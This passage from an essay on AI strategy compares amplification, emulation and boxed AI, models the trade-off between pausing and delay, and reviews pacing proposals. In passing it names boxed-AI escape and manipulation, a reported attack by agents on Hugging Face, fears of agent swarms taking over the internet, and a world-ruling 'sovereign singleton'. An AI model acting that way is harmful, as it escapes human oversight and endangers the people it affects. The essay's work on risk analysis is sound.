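| Whole brain emulation | Late 2040s if all goes well; Sandberg's median is 2064 | Unfaithful copies; groups of copies that seize power | Perhaps, through partial emulations and brain-like AI | Align a superintelligence | Almost total |
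| Boxed AI | As soon as anyone can build a superintelligence | Escape, manipulation, misuse by the owner | Yes, since somebody has to build the superintelligence | Check its answers and restrain rivals | Low at first, high once people need to check the answers |

The date for direct work by people is when they would finish the alignment research, while the dates for amplification and emulation are when better researchers could start. Those researchers might then need another ten years or more. Schons's date of the late 2040s is for emulating a generic human, not for copying a chosen person.

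### Bostrom on the order of arrival

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered which of these technologies people should want to arrive first. He distinguished state risks from step risks, a distinction that *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) later adopted. A state risk adds up for as long as civilisation stays in some condition. The danger from asteroids is a state risk, because the longer civilisation goes without a defence, the more likely it is that an asteroid will hit. A step risk belongs to a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and mostly depends on how well prepared people are for it. Waiting therefore adds to the state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

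Developing emulation first means going through two transitions instead of one, so this route is safer only if emulation reduces the danger of the second transition by more than the danger of the first. Bostrom discussed three ways it might do this. People might understand emulations better than they would understand an AI, emulations would start with human motives, and the takeoff to superintelligence might be slower. He had doubts about all three. He thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone who was very pessimistic about aligning AI, wasn't too worried about brain-like AI or the second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default. The last condition now looks doubtful, since most forecasts put AGI well before emulation.

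He viewed enhancing biological people more favourably, partly because, like tsvibt, he expected greater intelligence to help alignment more than it helps careless AI research. Enhancement would also change the world gradually as the children grew up, so its first transition would be milder than the sudden appearance of minds that anyone can copy.

### Two transitions in one formula

Let p be the chance that a route's better researchers arrive before AGI, and s the chance that the world gets through their arrival safely. Let a1 be the chance of an aligned superintelligence with their help, and a0 the chance without it. Then

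chance of success = p × s × a1 + (1 − p) × a0

In an example with invented inputs, the route is 25 years off and AGI takes 10 years on average, with the same chance of arriving each year, so p is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If s = 0.9, a1 = 0.6 and a0 = 0.3, the chance of success rises from 30% to 32%.

This gain is small because p is low, even though the enhanced or emulated researchers double the chance of aligning a superintelligence. Even with s = 0.95 and a1 = 0.9, the total would be only 35%, because in 92 cases out of 100 AGI arrives before the better researchers can contribute.

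Once the researchers do arrive, the detour improves the chance of success only if s × a1 is greater than a0. Here s × a1 is 0.54 and a0 is 0.3, so it does. The benefit depends heavily on a0, which may explain why most supporters of amplification are pessimists. If a0 is 5%, the same route nearly doubles the chance of success, to 9%. If a0 is 93%, as it roughly is for anyone who accepts Dalrymple's latest estimate, no value of a1 can make up for a 10% chance of disaster in the first transition, so an optimist should take the detour only if that transition is very safe.

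The formula also leaves out any harm that work on the route does if AGI comes first. Partial emulations might shorten the time to AGI, or the route might take money and talented people away from alignment. Without a delay, the gain is so small that a fall in a0 from 30% to just under 28% would cancel it. This is a serious objection to a large emulation programme, because even a little of the harm that tsvibt fears from partial emulations could be enough to cancel the gain.

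A delay changes the result. If nobody can build AGI for 15 years, p rises to 37% and success to 39%, and the detour does more good than harm as long as a0 is above 16%. The next table shows the same calculation for other delays and for a route that is 35 years away, which is closer to the dates for large genetic gains.

| Assured delay | Route 25 years off arrives before AGI | Overall success | Route 35 years off arrives before AGI | Overall success |
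|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 32% | 3% | 31% |
| 2 years | 10% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| 15 years | 37% | 39% | 14% | 33% |
| 30 years | 100% | 54% | 61% | 45% |

A two-year delay makes almost no difference to either route. The slow routes need a delay about as long as they take to complete.

These figures hold a0 at 30%, but ordinary researchers would keep working during a delay. Suppose 15 more years raise a0 to 40%. The delay alone then adds 10 percentage points, and the detour adds another 5, bringing the total to 45%. People who want amplification and people who want more time for direct research can therefore both support a halt and settle later how to use the time.

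### How long a delay people are asking for

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt through a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help the world through the transition, so their plan would need something like the last row of the table. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 is closer to the 15-year row.

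Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal about alignment, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

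Amodei had changed his mind about the pace for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training.

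Whether a year or two is enough depends on how close alignment is. In the simple race, if alignment takes 50 years on average and AGI takes 10, two guaranteed years raise the chance that alignment comes first from 17% to 20%. If alignment takes only 5 years on average, they raise it from 67% to 78%, which cuts the chance that AGI comes first by a third. So Amodei's claim is plausible only if alignment is already close, or if researchers can work much faster on present models than they did on earlier ones.

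The AI Futures Project disputes this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems speed up the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need China's agreement. The project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

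### What laboratories and governments have done

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development more generally and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

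Anthropic has taken smaller steps of the same kind on its own. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, it has moved the start of pretraining for that model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Evaluators embedded at the company have also begun work.

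Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. The figures are medians, and the uncertainty is wide:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

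The first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The second assumes that a company keeps to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted them as an experiment. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate.

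None of these measures could make a slow route much more likely to arrive before AGI. For a route 25 years away, a five-month delay would raise the chance from 8.2% to 8.6%. The measures could still help with direct research, especially if people use the extra months to check a model before it works on its successor, the stage where Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes to do the most damage.

In his second *Pacing the Frontier* essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the concern about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei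 to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't. These are fair questions, because a promise to stop is worth little if we don't know what evidence would trigger it. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators haven't received quite the access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

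Governments have done less to slow AI. After Amodei's first essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but Donald Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and at the end of November the speed limit was still one company's proposal for a law.

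The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people underestimate the chance that the two countries will agree not to build superintelligence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says sceptics assume the danger will stay as abstract and controversial as it is now. If AI improves gradually, then by the time superintelligence is close, people will be able to see the danger in what existing systems can do. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this, since it changed Amodei's mind. But the agreement Ord has in mind would come when systems are already close to superintelligence, and it would have to hold for decades to help the slow routes.

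### A moratorium that may collapse

So far the delay has had a guaranteed length. The 2026 memo on brain emulation considers a moratorium that could collapse in any month. It assumes that AGI already exists, that governments have stopped its further development, and that emulations then take 12 months to build. If the monthly chance of collapse is h, the moratorium survives for T months with probability e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months sooner matters only if the collapse would have come in those last Δ months. For small Δ, the probability of that is about

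Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The value is low if h is very small, because the moratorium would have lasted until emulations arrived anyway, or if h is large, because it would have collapsed long before then. The value is highest when h = 1/T, which means a moratorium that lasts 12 months on average. By the memo's estimate, $100 million spent before AGI brings emulations forward by about 0.3 months, so in the best case it raises the chance that they arrive in time by 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percentage points. The memo's more realistic estimate is 0.3 points.

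The author then guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all and a 10% chance that countries could sustain such a moratorium. If both are true, the author assumes that getting emulations in time would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.3% by 1% by 10% gives a reduction of three in a million for $100 million. All of these inputs are guesses, and raising both 10% chances to 50% would make the result 25 times as large. The structure of the calculation is more persuasive than its answer, since it makes the value of emulation research depend directly on the chance of a moratorium.

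Suppose a route takes 25 years, and a moratorium has a constant yearly chance of collapse and lasts 25 years on average. The moratorium then has a 37% chance of lasting until the route is complete. Completing the route a year sooner raises that chance by 1.5 percentage points, so even with a moratorium, faster work on enhancement helps only modestly unless it saves many years.

An uncertain moratorium can give the slow routes a better chance than an assured delay of the same average length. Suppose a moratorium lasts 15 years on average but could end at any time, and AGI takes another 10 years on average after it ends. A route 25 years off then has a 40% chance of arriving before AGI, compared with 37% for an assured 15-year delay, because some of these moratoriums last 30 or 40 years, long enough to complete the route. But the uncertain moratorium also has a 28% chance of collapsing within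 five years, which would leave anyone who had relied on it with half-trained researchers or an unfinished emulation.

### The people who die while others wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, so people would die because of a delay even if it made superintelligence safer. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but could die before the operation.

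His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

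The 97% compares launching now with never launching, and hardly anyone proposes to wait for ever. A second model therefore lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. If people launch after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − risk at time t) × 1,400

The first term is the life people can expect while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the long life that follows. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times that maximise this total, including these:

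| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If research achieves almost nothing, people age while the risk barely falls, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is so high that even a small reduction justifies it.

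None of the waits in this part of the table reaches 25 years, but this is weaker evidence against the slow routes than it seems, because the model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Amplification or emulation would raise the chance of success late and by a large amount. With the earlier invented numbers, launching at once with a 30% chance of success gives 0.3 × 1,400, or 420 years. Waiting 25 years for the better researchers, with a 54% chance of getting through both transitions, gives about 19 years during the wait and 405 afterwards, or roughly 423. The two choices are almost equal by this measure, even though waiting nearly doubles humanity's chance of survival. The figure for waiting also assumes that a moratorium holds for all 25 years.

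They are equal because Bostrom counts only people alive now, nearly half of whom would die during the wait. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than that year's background risk. Going from 30% to 54% in 25 years is a relative rise of about 2.4% a year. For an average person in Bostrom's model, the background risk is a 2.5% yearly chance of dying. Somebody who cares about all future generations would instead count the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, and waiting would be a mistake only if that chance exceeded 2.4% a year.

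Bostrom left the interests of future generations for another paper. He says he would not argue that his stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also accepts that people want things the calculation omits, such as good lives for their children. One reader accused him of justifying a deal that kills 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. He answered that the simple model covers only life expectancy, and that later models account for people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. Another reader thought the paper made a point that people worried about AI prefer not to hear, that a pause would badly harm billions of people now alive.

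In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom expects an early launch to benefit older people more than young people, other things being equal. He and Häggström therefore presumably disagree about the size of the risk as well as ethics.

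Häggström's description is only partly fair, because Bostrom does recommend a pause, after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is 20 years away by default, the starting risk is 50%, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI exists. After that, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for the next year. If decision-makers in this scenario could choose any date, they would do best to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

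That advice is the opposite of what the slow routes need, and it depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes. He chose the rates to illustrate the idea. If Hubinger and Leike are right that supervision gets much harder once people can't check a system's work, research might slow down then. People would also have to keep the new system harmless while they studied it, so a pause after AGI has some of the problems of a boxed AI. The pause would have to last 1.3 years, but Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

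He distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, which he finds relatively attractive because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government can impose a longer moratorium, but a national security exemption could push the work into the military. An international ban could last longest, but it also has the greatest risk of becoming permanent or leading to a global police state. Only an international ban could plausibly last the 25 or 30 years that amplification and emulation require, so supporters of those routes have to accept the kind of pause that worries him most.

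Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Less careful developers might continue in other countries or in secret. Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. This last problem is especially bad if the delay lasts decades, because by then anybody with a fairly ordinary computer might be able to build a dangerous system. But a campaign for a pause could do some good even if it failed, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

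### What each strategy asks of the world

Wei Dai compared strategies in a different way in 2019, in a post called *AI Safety "Success Stories"*. He had noticed that AI safety researchers use similar words for quite different goals, so he described five ways in which things might go well and considered what each would require:

- A "sovereign singleton" is a Friendly AI that takes over the world and runs it for humanity's benefit. It requires the most difficult safety work and a large lead over rival systems, but afterwards it depends very little on people behaving well.
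- A "pivotal tool" is an oracle, or an AI that does limited tasks, which its owners use once to make the world safe. The safety work is easier, but the owners need a large lead and have to be trustworthy.
- A "corrigible contender" does what its user wants and competes with other AI systems. Its makers need no lead, but they can't give up any capability for the sake of safety, or their system will lose.
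- An "interim quality-of-life improver" is a limited, fairly safe AI that people use while world powers hold back anything stronger. It requires little of safety researchers and a great deal of governments.
- A "research assistant" helps a project that is slightly ahead to extend its lead or to do safety research, and so prepares the way for one of the others.

Dai's comparison has no probabilities, so it is less precise than the formula but harder to manipulate by choosing convenient inputs. It also shows that an easier technical problem usually comes with a harder political one. In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped for the first of these strategies, Karnofsky's tool could serve as the second, and today's laboratories rely on a mixture of the third and the fifth.

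The interim improver is the only one of the five that assumes strong coordination between countries, and the only one that allows for amplification or emulation. It is also a partial answer to Bostrom, because limited AI systems might save some of the people who would otherwise die during the delay. Bostrom calculates that if everyone knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years would now. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and reach patients worldwide.
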